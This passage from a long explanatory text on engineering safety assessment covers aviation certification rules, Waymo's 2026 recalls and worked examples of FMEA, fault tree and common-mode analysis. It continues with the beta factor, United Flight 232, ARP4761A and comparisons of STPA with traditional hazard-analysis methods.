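| USAir flight 427, 1994 | Reliable backup for the rudder controls, and the ability to land with a jammed control | Requirements for flight control failures and jams |
| Alaska Airlines flight 261, 2000 | As far as possible, wear should not lead to catastrophe | Mandatory status for maintenance tasks that the safety assessment identifies as necessary, and guidance on wear |
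| Boeing 787 battery fires, 2013 | Full justification of assumptions and suitable conservatism for new technology | Guidance on assumptions, data and extra conservatism |

None of these recommendations includes a numerical limit on latent failures. The limit in the rule came from advisory groups. Several groups that the FAA set up in the 1990s each proposed ways to manage latent failures, but their criteria were inconsistent. In 2006, the FAA asked a new group for a single set of criteria, which the group delivered in 2010. European regulators adopted the proposals in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024.

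That was thirty years after the crash of flight 427 and fourteen years after the group finished its work. In the meantime, the FAA imposed special conditions on individual designs, and manufacturers commonly specified inspections for hidden failures. The new requirements apply to manufacturers seeking certification, so they do not automatically reopen the assessments of aircraft already flying.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

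Developers of automated cars can go through the cycle of incident and revision much faster because they can update the software of an entire fleet at once. In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

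A similar problem had returned by November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three Waymo cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 11 November the department barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

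About a week later, the company filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles were involved, all of Waymo's driverless cars. The filing on closed lanes lists 11 cases and no final remedy, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem.

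Freeway driving had been within the cars' operational design domain. Removing it limits the risk while engineers work on a fix. The June recall evidently did not eliminate this kind of error, which shows why the last step of the loop includes evaluating the result.

Waymo's overall record looks good. In comparisons the company has published, its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Injury crashes happen often enough for their rate to be measured, so this is much stronger evidence than any calculation made before the cars went into service. Deaths are much rarer, so a similar comparison for them would take hundreds of millions of miles.

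An average injury rate would also not have revealed the problem with closed lanes, because none of the 11 cases caused a collision. Engineers need the mileage data to estimate how often known types of crashes happen, and they need individual incident reports to discover hazards they have missed.

### Harm and design changes

Under this practice, people may have to die before anyone corrects the assessment. Correction is also slow for the rarest events. If a catastrophic condition has a true rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit, the first accident in the thousand-aircraft fleet would take 33 years on average to occur, and the airlines would have retired the aircraft by then.

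Precursors to a serious accident can prompt an earlier revision. The 787 battery fires exposed a false assumption without killing anyone, and California acted on Waymo's freeway errors before they had caused a reported injury. In both cases the authorities restricted the system before the manufacturer had a remedy. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on pilots to cope until a remedy was ready, although the crash had cast doubt on the assumption that they would.

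Restrictions can themselves cause harm. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, a ban that sends passengers back to ordinary cars could cause more injuries than it prevents. An overall injury rate is not enough to show whether it would, because the risk may differ between freeways and city streets. Still, a temporary restriction seems the better default when nobody understands a serious fault, because the operator can lift it later.

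A successful correction creates another difficulty, because the evidence collected so far comes from a system that no longer exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a = 1 and b = 10⁷ hours, a fleet has one accident in 30 million hours, and the manufacturer fixes the cause. The analyst could treat the old record in several ways:

| Treatment of the old record | Estimated accident rate per hour |
|---|---|
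| Keep the accident and the hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the accident but keep the hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Discard the record and start again | 10⁻⁷ |

Removing the accident from the record is reasonable if the fix works and affects nothing else. But a manufacturer that did this after every accident would always have a record of zero accidents, however many people had died. Starting the record again avoids that problem but throws away useful experience with the parts that did not change. If the software changes every few weeks, starting again each time would leave almost no record.

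The FAA requires at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety assessment, which may conclude that the existing one still applies. Before relying on the service history of a similar system, a manufacturer should identify the differences and explain why the history is still relevant. The NTSB suggested in 2006 that certifying a new version of an old design could itself prompt a reassessment of its safety-critical systems. The 737 MAX was such a version. Decades of service with earlier 737s provided no evidence about how crews would respond to MCAS, because those aircraft did not have it.

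## Analysing one system with FMEA, FTA and CMA

Corrections after an accident come too late for the people on board, so engineers analyse a system in several ways before it enters service to look for causes they may have missed. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with each part and work upward to the effects of its failures. In a fault tree analysis (FTA), they start with one failure condition and work downward to its causes. In a common mode analysis (CMA), they check whether failures they treated as independent really are.

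The US armed forces set out FMEA in a 1949 procedure, and H.A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed FTA in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low probability of success that NASA lost interest in numerical risk analysis and relied on FMEA and similar methods. NASA began using fault trees more seriously after the Challenger accident in 1986.

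### Adding a power supply and a monitor

This section extends the two-channel example to show what each analysis contributes. Both channels now draw power from one supply, which fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Each channel still fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Nine in ten of these failures stop the channel, and the rest make it send wrong commands.

A monitor compares each channel's commands with its own calculation and switches off a channel that is wrong. The monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so mechanics test it every 100 flight hours. Flights still last one hour. The function stopping and the aircraft obeying a wrong command are both catastrophic. Analysts would often give each its own fault tree, but a single tree keeps the example short.

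### FMEA: from each part to its effects

For an FMEA, the analyst needs a list of parts, drawings of how they connect, and failure rates. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. List the ways in which each part can fail, known as its failure modes.
2. Suppose that one of them occurs while everything else works, and trace its effect on the channel, the function and the aircraft.
3. Record how the crew or the mechanics would discover it.
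4. Add up the rates of failure modes that have the same effect.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | Stops sending commands | Channel B carries on alone | Alert to the crew | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Channel A | Sends wrong commands | Monitor switches off A, and B carries on alone | Monitor, then alert to the crew | 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor | Stops checking | None by itself | Test every 100 flight hours | 10⁻⁶ |
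| Power supply | Produces no power | Both channels stop | Obvious at once | 10⁻⁶ |

Channel B has the same two rows as channel A. A row such as "stops sending commands" may summarise dozens of faults in the components that produce, process or transmit the command.

The last row rules out the design because one failure of the supply stops both channels. This breaks the ban on catastrophic single failures, and the failure rate is a thousand times the numerical target. The original calculation of 10⁻¹⁰ did not include the supply. The analyst found the problem by asking what happens when each part fails.

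The monitor's row is easier to overlook because the failure has no effect by itself. It matters only if a channel later sends wrong commands, and the FMEA worksheet has no row for that combination. Analysts could add one, but a system with 5,000 failure modes has about 12.5 million pairs and far more groups of three. An FMEA is therefore a systematic search for dangerous single failures, but it covers only the combinations that analysts think to add.

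Outside aviation, teams often rank the rows by a "risk priority number". *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) uses it to select the failure modes that need a countermeasure. Engineers usually calculate it by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The supply failure might score 10 for severity but only 2 for frequency and 1 for detection, which gives 20. A moderately serious fault that scores 5 on each scale gets 125. A team that worked down the list by number would deal with the moderate fault first, even though the supply failure would destroy the aircraft.

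### FTA: from the failure condition to its causes

For an FTA, the analyst needs the failure condition, the design, and the rates from the FMEA. They write the failure condition at the top and repeatedly ask what could directly cause it. If any one of several causes is enough, they join them with an OR gate. If all of them have to occur, they use an AND gate. They stop at "basic events", for which they have a rate or probability. The tree for the example looks like this:

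- The function stops or the aircraft obeys a wrong command (OR)
  - Both channels stop working (AND)
    - Channel A stops working (OR): it stops by itself, or it sends wrong commands and the monitor switches it off, or the supply fails
    - Channel B stops working (OR): the same three causes
  - A wrong command gets through (AND)
    - Channel A or channel B sends wrong commands (OR)
    - The monitor has already failed

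The tree can also be written as a formula in which + means OR and multiplication means AND. Let S be a failure of the supply and M a failed monitor. Let A₀ mean that channel A stops by itself and A₁ that it sends wrong commands, with B₀ and B₁ for channel B. The tree becomes

(A₀ + A₁ + S)(B₀ + B₁ + S) + (A₁ + B₁)M.

The analyst multiplies this out and removes every combination that contains a smaller one. The combination of S and A₀, for instance, adds nothing, because S is enough alone. This leaves

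S + A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ + A₁B₁ + A₁M + B₁M.

Each of these seven terms is a minimal cut set, a combination of just enough events to cause the failure condition. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) points out that small cut sets indicate where a system is vulnerable. The smallest here is S, the single failure that the FMEA revealed. The last two are the combinations of a wrong command and a failed monitor that the worksheet did not cover.

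The probability of each cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. For the monitor, as for the standby channel earlier, the calculation uses the full interval between tests, which gives 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 10⁻⁴.

| Minimal cut sets | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| The supply fails | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both channels stop by themselves | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One channel stops and the other sends wrong commands (two cut sets) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
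| Both channels send wrong commands | 10⁻¹² |
| One channel sends wrong commands after the monitor has failed (two cut sets) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | 1.0003 × 10⁻⁶ |

The supply accounts for nearly the whole total. An analyst who calculated the tree one gate at a time could easily miss this. Each channel stops working with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, including supply failures, and multiplying the probabilities for the two channels gives 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is about 8,000 times too low because it treats one supply as two that fail independently. The supply appears twice in the tree, and the analyst has to recognise that both entries are the same event.

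The designers now give each channel its own supply. This makes 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁰ the correct probability that both channels stop working, if all failures are independent. Adding 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a wrong command while the monitor has failed gives about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly a third of the target. No cut set has only one member. The design also meets the limits on latent failures, since the probability that the monitor has failed is 10⁻⁴, below 1/1000, and the wrong commands that would then cause the catastrophe have a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, below 10⁻⁵.

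The FAA calls the events in a cut set "sufficient" to cause the failure condition, whereas *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes a cut set as a condition that is not sufficient. The order of events can make the difference. If the monitor fails after it has switched off channel A, no wrong command gets through. Order hardly affects this example, because a failed monitor has usually been broken for many flights, but it may matter a great deal elsewhere. For systems that move between states in ways a fault tree cannot easily represent, the FAA recommends Markov analysis, which models each state and the rates of moving between them.

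### CMA: questioning every AND gate

Every multiplication in the fault tree assumes that the events are independent. Gleirscher and Carlan's example of a train door controller shows how easily analysts can make this assumption. Their fault tree for a train departing with its doors open includes a cut set in which an optical encoder (a sensor that measures movement) and some additional infrared sensors all fail. To keep the example simple, Gleirscher and Carlan do not discuss common cause failures, such as a loose connector that could disable both kinds of sensor at once.

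In a CMA, the analyst takes each AND gate and asks what could make all its inputs true together. The analyst lists the possible shared causes and gives, for each one, a design change, a precaution or evidence that it cannot occur. The revised example has two AND gates. One requires both channels to stop working, and the other requires a channel to send wrong commands and the monitor to miss them.

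| Possible shared cause | Both channels stop working | A wrong command gets past the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification omits a valid manoeuvre, and both channels shut down when pilots fly it | The specification gives the channel and the monitor the same wrong limit |
| Software | The same program crashes in both channels on the same input | The channel and the monitor use the same faulty routine |
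| Manufacture | Both channels contain capacitors from one bad batch | A bad batch of chips upsets the channel and disables the monitor |
| Maintenance | A mechanic makes the same mistake on both channels in one visit | A mechanic loads the wrong settings into the channel and the monitor |
| Environment | Cooling fails in the bay that holds both channels | Heat upsets the channel and disables the monitor |
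| Shared parts | Both channels' cables pass through one connector | One faulty sensor supplies both the channel and the monitor |

Identical channels can protect against random hardware faults but not against a software error, because the same program will fail in the same way when it receives the same input. Using different programs written by separate teams helps, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that such programs do not fail independently.

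The monitor needs as much attention as the channels. The FAA does not allow a common cause to defeat both a part and whatever is supposed to contain its failure. Suppose the designers connected the monitor to channel A's new supply. A complete loss of power would stop channel A, which is harmless while channel B works. But a drop in voltage might make channel A send wrong commands and stop the monitor from checking them. Removing the shared supply would then have introduced a different single failure, and the remedy would be to power the monitor separately.

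### The beta factor

Some shared causes may remain after the CMA, and analysts often represent them with a beta factor, β. This is the share of a channel's failures that they assume to have a common cause and therefore to disable the other channel too. If each channel fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight is approximately

[(1 − β)λ]² + βλ.

With λ = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1 per cent, common causes contribute the 10⁻⁷ found earlier, which is a thousand times the result for independent failures. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives an example of why β is rarely zero, in which two valves of similar design and manufacture are on parallel lines with the same workload and environment.

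Adding a third identical channel would barely reduce the probability of losing all the channels. The basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every channel in the group, so the total would still be about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁵ if all three were independent. More refined models allow a common cause to disable only some of the channels.

β is difficult to measure. By the same calculation as for the 787 battery, an assessor would need to observe 299 channel failures, none of them shared, to show with 95 per cent confidence that β is no more than 1 per cent. That many failures would take about 30 million hours of channel operation.

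Analysts can instead score the system's defences. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of digital systems in nuclear plants, uses a method derived from work by Humphreys. The analyst grades eight aspects of the defences, such as physical separation, looks up the points for each grade, and divides the total by 51,000 to get β. If every aspect received the same grade, the two-channel example would come out as follows:

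| Grade for all eight aspects | β | Probability of losing both channels per flight |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.072 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 0.017 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D | 0.0042 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| E (best) | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ |

Even with the best possible grades, the design misses aviation's target by a factor of ten. The study describes the scoring as simple to apply and more structured than plain judgement, which seems fair, but the points are not measurements of this system. The study also extends the method to components that belong to several groups, with a separate β for each group. For example, a channel might share software with a second channel and a location with a different component.

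The beta factor also has a limited role in aviation, because the FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure. Designers therefore have to remove any known cause that disables both channels, even if its calculated probability is 10⁻¹². They can still use β to show how much the result depends on independence.

The same sensitivity applies to the monitor. If one wrong-command failure in a hundred also got past a working monitor, wrong commands would reach the aircraft at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times the contribution in the fault tree. A beta factor for identical channels would not be a good guide to that fraction, because the monitor is a different kind of device from the channels.

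### How the analyses correct one another

Analysts often take the basic events of a fault tree from the FMEA, so a failure mode missing from the worksheet may also be missing from the tree. The FAA notes that a component FMEA typically identifies only the dominant failure modes, which may not be enough to show that no single failure causes a catastrophe. It suggests using the fault tree to direct a closer search for obscure failure modes.

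In the example, the FMEA worksheet lists the monitor as catching wrong commands, so in the fault tree such a command gets through only if two failures occur. An analyst looking at that AND gate can ask whether a single fault could satisfy both conditions. The FAA's example of an obscure failure mode is an intermittent short circuit in the path of the signal that the monitor checks.

Such a fault could occur if the designers, to avoid false alarms, have the monitor ignore disagreements that last less than a tenth of a second. A damaged wire could then corrupt the command in shorter bursts, with the count restarting each time the signal recovers. The monitor would work as designed, but the aircraft would receive repeated wrong commands. The analyst has to add this fault to the FMEA and to the fault tree as a cut set with one member. The fault breaks the single-failure rule no matter how rare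 it is, so the designers might change the monitor to count repeated short disagreements.

The CMA changes the fault tree too. If the analysts find that a cooling failure stops both channels, they add it to the tree as another single event that leads directly to the top event. Moving one channel to another bay removes that event, but the analysts then have to examine the new location, which may have different equipment nearby and a different cable route.

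For complex systems with redundant channels, the FAA says that an FMEA and a fault tree may be necessary, even without numbers, to find out "whether redundancy actually exists". In the original example, the channels were not redundant because both depended on one supply. The structure of the fault tree was enough to show this, whatever the failure rates.

All three analyses can miss the same error. If one engineer prepares them all from a drawing that shows separate supplies where the aircraft has only one, the FMEA, FTA and CMA may agree and all be wrong. The protection that the extra analyses give therefore depends partly on whether they use different information.

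### Zonal and particular risk analysis

Circuit diagrams show which parts are connected, but two unconnected parts may sit a few centimetres apart in the aircraft. Engineers therefore supplement CMA with two analyses of the physical installation.

In a zonal safety analysis, analysts go through the aircraft one area at a time and check how the equipment in each area could interfere with other equipment. They consider clearances, how installers might route and support the cables, and the mistakes a mechanic might make while working there. For example, a leaking pipe may be a minor problem for its own system but a serious one for a computer underneath it.

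In a particular risk analysis, analysts take one event from outside the systems under study and trace everything it could damage. The FAA's examples include fire, bird strikes, burst tyres, lightning, leaking fluids and fragments from rotating machines. In the two-channel example, a zonal analysis might show that both channels' cables run along the same wall of the wheel bay. Analysts would then use a particular risk analysis to check whether a burst tyre could cut them both.

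Either analysis may reveal failure modes that nobody would otherwise foresee. Their results also belong in the fault tree, because the tree may show two unrelated cable failures joined by an AND gate when one burst tyre could cut both cables.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, was cruising from Denver towards Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. The break-up disabled the system attached to that engine, and fragments cut the lines of the other two in the tail. All three systems lost their fluid, and the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces.

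The crew had no procedure for this, because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible. With help from a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger, they steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

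An FMEA of the hydraulics that considered one leak at a time would have shown that the other two systems could take over. A fault tree limited to failures inside the hydraulics would have contained a reassuring cut set with three members. Suppose, for illustration, that each system failed once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour would be

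10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².

If the tail engine throws out fragments once in ten million hours, and one time in ten they disable all three systems, the probability of losing all three this way is 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten thousand times the 10⁻¹² calculated for independent failures. More reliable pumps and valves would reduce only the probability of independent failures.

The three hydraulic systems were separate circuits, but their lines ran close together in the tail, next to an engine. Engineers use zonal analysis to look for this arrangement, and in a particular risk analysis they would start with the broken disk and trace the possible paths of its fragments. They could not have kept the lines out of the tail, because the control surfaces there needed hydraulic power. After the accident, McDonnell Douglas added a shut-off valve to one of the systems so that damage in the tail would no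 longer drain the fluid needed elsewhere. The valve limited the consequences of such damage without requiring engineers to predict exactly where a fragment would go.

Investigators traced the disk's break to a manufacturing flaw in the metal, from which a fatigue crack had grown, and United's inspectors had failed to detect the crack. This history would have been hard to include in a reliability calculation. Redundant hydraulics were supposed to protect the aircraft from failures in the hydraulic systems, but the dangerous event began in an engine.

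The ban on catastrophic single failures in section 25.1309 still does not cover an engine rotor that bursts and throws out fragments. The FAA deals with such failures under separate rules, one of which requires manufacturers to take design precautions to minimise the hazard. That may be the only practical approach, as no aircraft could survive every possible fragment. It also means that a fault tree can meet the numerical target for losing the hydraulics while the risk from the engine is assessed elsewhere.

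### The 2023 revision, ARP4761A

Manufacturers commonly organise these analyses according to a guideline from the standards body SAE International. In December 2023, SAE International replaced the original, *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996, 331 pages), with a revision, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (692 pages). The revision does not cover aircraft already in service, which have separate guidelines, or security threats, such as an attacker who disables both channels with the same message.

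Some of the additional pages formalise existing practice. Practitioners had been assessing the aircraft as a whole informally for years, according to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, an article by Jama Software, which sells tools for this work. The revision divides the initial hazard assessment into one for the aircraft and one for each system. It also adds two assessments of the whole aircraft, one of the proposed design and one of the finished design. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), engineers classify the aircraft's failure conditions, examine the proposed architecture against them, and use the results to derive requirements for the individual systems.

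Failures in different systems can be dangerous together. Suppose channel A's supply also powers the pilots' airspeed display. The channel team may regard the loss of one channel as tolerable, and the display team may regard a blank display the same way, but neither has assessed what happens when the crew loses both at once. The FAA warns that failure conditions classed as minor or major by themselves can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

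The revision also recognises cascading effects analysis, in which engineers trace the further failures that one failure triggers. For example, if supply A fails and its load automatically switches to supply B, the extra load may make B shut down too. This can happen even if the two supplies share no component, location or manufacturing fault, so an analyst who looked only for those could miss it.

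Analysts can also add model-based safety analysis. They build a computer model of the system in which each fault can be switched on or off, and software searches for the smallest sets of faults that lead to the failure condition. The example has six basic events and only 64 combinations, which a computer could check one by one. With 50 events there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the tools use more efficient search methods. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* names xSAP as one such tool. Automatic searches help cover the combinations of faults that FMEA leaves out, but they include only the faults and connections in the model. If the model omits that both cables pass through one connector, the software will not find the shared failure.

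A new appendix explains how to assign development assurance levels, which determine how rigorously a company must develop and check its software and electronics. A function whose failure would be catastrophic requires the highest level. According to Jama Software, individual components keep the function's level unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, in which case they may qualify for a lower one.

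In the two-channel example, claiming that the channels have independent software could therefore lead developers to check each program less. If both programs contained the same error, the calculated probability of losing both channels would be too low, and the developers would be less likely to find the error.

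## What a second analysis adds

In the two-channel example, analysts used the fault tree to find combinations missing from the FMEA worksheet, and the CMA to find shared causes missing from the fault tree. A second analysis that turns up nothing new is harder to interpret, because the list of hazards may be complete or both groups of analysts may have overlooked the same things.

### Shared blind spots

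Suppose a system has 100 hazards and each of two teams misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second team misses about a fifth of the hazards the first missed, so the probability that both miss a given hazard is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and about 4 hazards go unfound. If the second team misses half of the hazards the first missed, the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and 10 go unfound. Each team finds 80 hazards in both cases, so neither team's results alone are enough to tell the cases apart.

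A similar calculation shows how much reassurance to take from a second analysis that finds nothing. Say there is a 20 per cent chance that the first team has left out one serious hazard, and let d be the probability that the second team would overlook it too. If the second team reports nothing new, the chance that the hazard is still there is

0.2d ÷ (0.8 + 0.2d).

| Chance that the second team overlooks what the first overlooked (d) | Remaining chance of a missing hazard |
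|---|---|
| 20 per cent (independent) | 4.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

A value of 50 per cent could easily arise from a shared drawing. Suppose 9 of the 100 hazards involve connections missing from the drawings, and each team overlooks one in eight of the other 91. Each team then overlooks about 20 hazards, and about 10 appear on neither list. A third team with the same drawings would reduce the number missed by every team only to about 9. Correcting the drawings before the first two teams start would reduce it to 1 or 2.

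Shared assumptions have the same effect. Analysts who accepted Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS would probably all have classified an MCAS failure the same way. Teams may also take their lists of failure modes from the same handbook, or have learned the job from the same people. Even teams with nothing in common tend to overlook the subtler hazards, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the harder inputs.

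Some doubts are lost before any analyst can record them. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can cope with the planned flight, but its specifications are missing and the managers never follow this up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too much to do, but isn't sure that it matters and stays quiet. A second team working from the meeting's minutes would not learn of the engineer's concern.

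Having many independent-minded people check a result can help less than one would hope. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light, which found that for more than a century physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their values, despite checking one another's work.

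### Two hospital teams

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the work of two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 the teams had separately applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers had already reported that both teams divided the process into five main steps and each listed 50 potential failures. Only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have tackled them in a different order.

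Together the teams listed 83 different failures, so adding the other team's list would have made either list two-thirds longer. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. One team listed 17 of the other's 50, or 34 per cent. If that team found the same share of all failures, there were about 50 ÷ 0.34 = 147 in total, and 64 were on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

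The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights were independent. If the teams tended to miss the same failures, the true total was probably higher. It could also be lower if the researchers counted two descriptions of the same failure as separate failures.

Nobody knew the true total, but the trust's incident reports provided a partial check. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, which neither team had included although they were the most commonly reported failure, and two were cases where the drug chart gave the wrong route for the medicine. A consultant who reviewed the lists also noticed that they left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

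The nine incidents are 41 per cent of the 22, close to the 44 per cent of failures missing from both lists in the estimate above. This is probably a coincidence, because seven of the nine were of a single type and staff report only a small fraction of incidents. Still, the teams could have learned about omitted doses by reading the trust's own reports, which would probably have cost less than assembling another team. Shebl and colleagues recommend using such records alongside the participants' experience.

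### STPA

The two hospital teams used the same method. Analysts can also use a method that asks a different question. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 program versions with John Knight, later introduced system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe commands, whether or not any part has failed. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which dangerous states could lead to them.
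2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a computer, a pilot or a manager.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or to maintain it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each unsafe case could arise, for instance because the feedback arrives late, and write requirements to prevent it.

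In the two-channel example, one command is the monitor's instruction to switch off a channel:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not give it | A channel sends wrong commands, but the monitor accepts them because both use the same outdated airspeed |
| The monitor gives it in the wrong situation | Channel A has already stopped, and the monitor switches off channel B because of a small error that the pilots could have handled |
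| The monitor gives it too late | The aircraft has already pitched up steeply |
| The monitor stops it too soon | The monitor reconnects a channel after a restart, although the fault is still there |

STPA can add something even where the fault tree covers the same events, as when channel A has already stopped. The tree counts a stopped channel A combined with a faulty channel B as a loss of the function, because the monitor will switch B off. An analyst using STPA would ask whether the monitor should switch B off when it is the only channel left. The answer may depend on the size of the error, so the designers would need a requirement for this situation.

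STPA does not produce a probability, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone to show that a catastrophic condition meets the 10⁻⁹ target.

### Comparisons between methods

Most published comparisons favour STPA. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applies STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes, the worked example in ARP4761. An MIT report on the same example, quoted in the mailing-list post *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

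In the same thread, Matthew Squair pointed out that the comparison was only with the guideline's worked example. Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods. Ladkin was wary of generalising from it, but agreed that engineers need something better than the traditional methods. A worked example may leave out hazards for brevity. Anyone who redoes it can also read the published answer first, so the two analyses are not independent.

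*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more realistic test, sponsored by the FAA. About 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers then compared both sets of results with problems found in service that neither group of analysts had known about. The experts had found real flaws that the original teams had missed. Most also believed that STPA would have identified the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

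The design usefully kept the known problems from the analysts, so the results could be checked against them. But if the organisers chose systems because such problems had come to light, the standard methods were bound to look bad. The main findings also cover what STPA added, but not how many hazards only the standard methods found. Thomas co-wrote the handbook on STPA, and the findings come from surveys of the participants. The findings are good evidence that STPA can reveal hazards that other analysts miss, but they do not show how many hazards remain after both analyses.

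*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) noted that the people who developed STPA had carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. In one, on a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, analysts using STPA found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of two official documents.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The STPA results came from an earlier study, Sulaman et al.'s *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, which identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the method's first step. A different researcher then did the FMEA from the same system description, without reviewing the STPA results. The FMEA worksheet had more than 20 rows, and the two analyses took about the same time. The researchers matched up the hazards and concluded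 that the methods gave similar results.

This contrasts with the hospital study, in which two teams used the same method and produced very different lists. One reason may be that the FMEA of the braking system covered software defects, interfaces and attackers as well as broken parts. Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the person. The number of shared hazards also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. When the second researcher reviewed the first's matching, he found one more hazard that both methods had identified.

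Other comparisons suggest that the best method depends on the hazard. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants using "misuse cases", descriptions of how people might use a system wrongly, were better than those using FMEA at identifying failures in user interaction but worse at identifying failures in the system's inner workings. Teikari, reviewing methods for nuclear control systems in 2014, reported that STPA had revealed faults that traditional methods missed, but only in some systems. For software-intensive systems, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* finds STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider the loss or malfunction of each function.

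Engineers have also begun to generate hazard scenarios with language models, as in the 2026 aviation study mentioned earlier. A second list then takes very little effort to produce, but more lists do not necessarily cover more hazards. If engineers ran one model ten times on the faulty drawings from the earlier example, all ten lists would probably omit the nine hazards missing from the drawings. Tests on published examples such as the wheel brakes are also hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answers in training. A fairer test would use an unpublished system with known flaws and count the flaws that the model found and the human analysts had missed.

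### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Two analyses can also support the same claim about a finished system. Safety engineers call this a two-legged argument. For Sizewell B's protection software, one leg was the quality of the development process and the other was an evaluation of the finished product.

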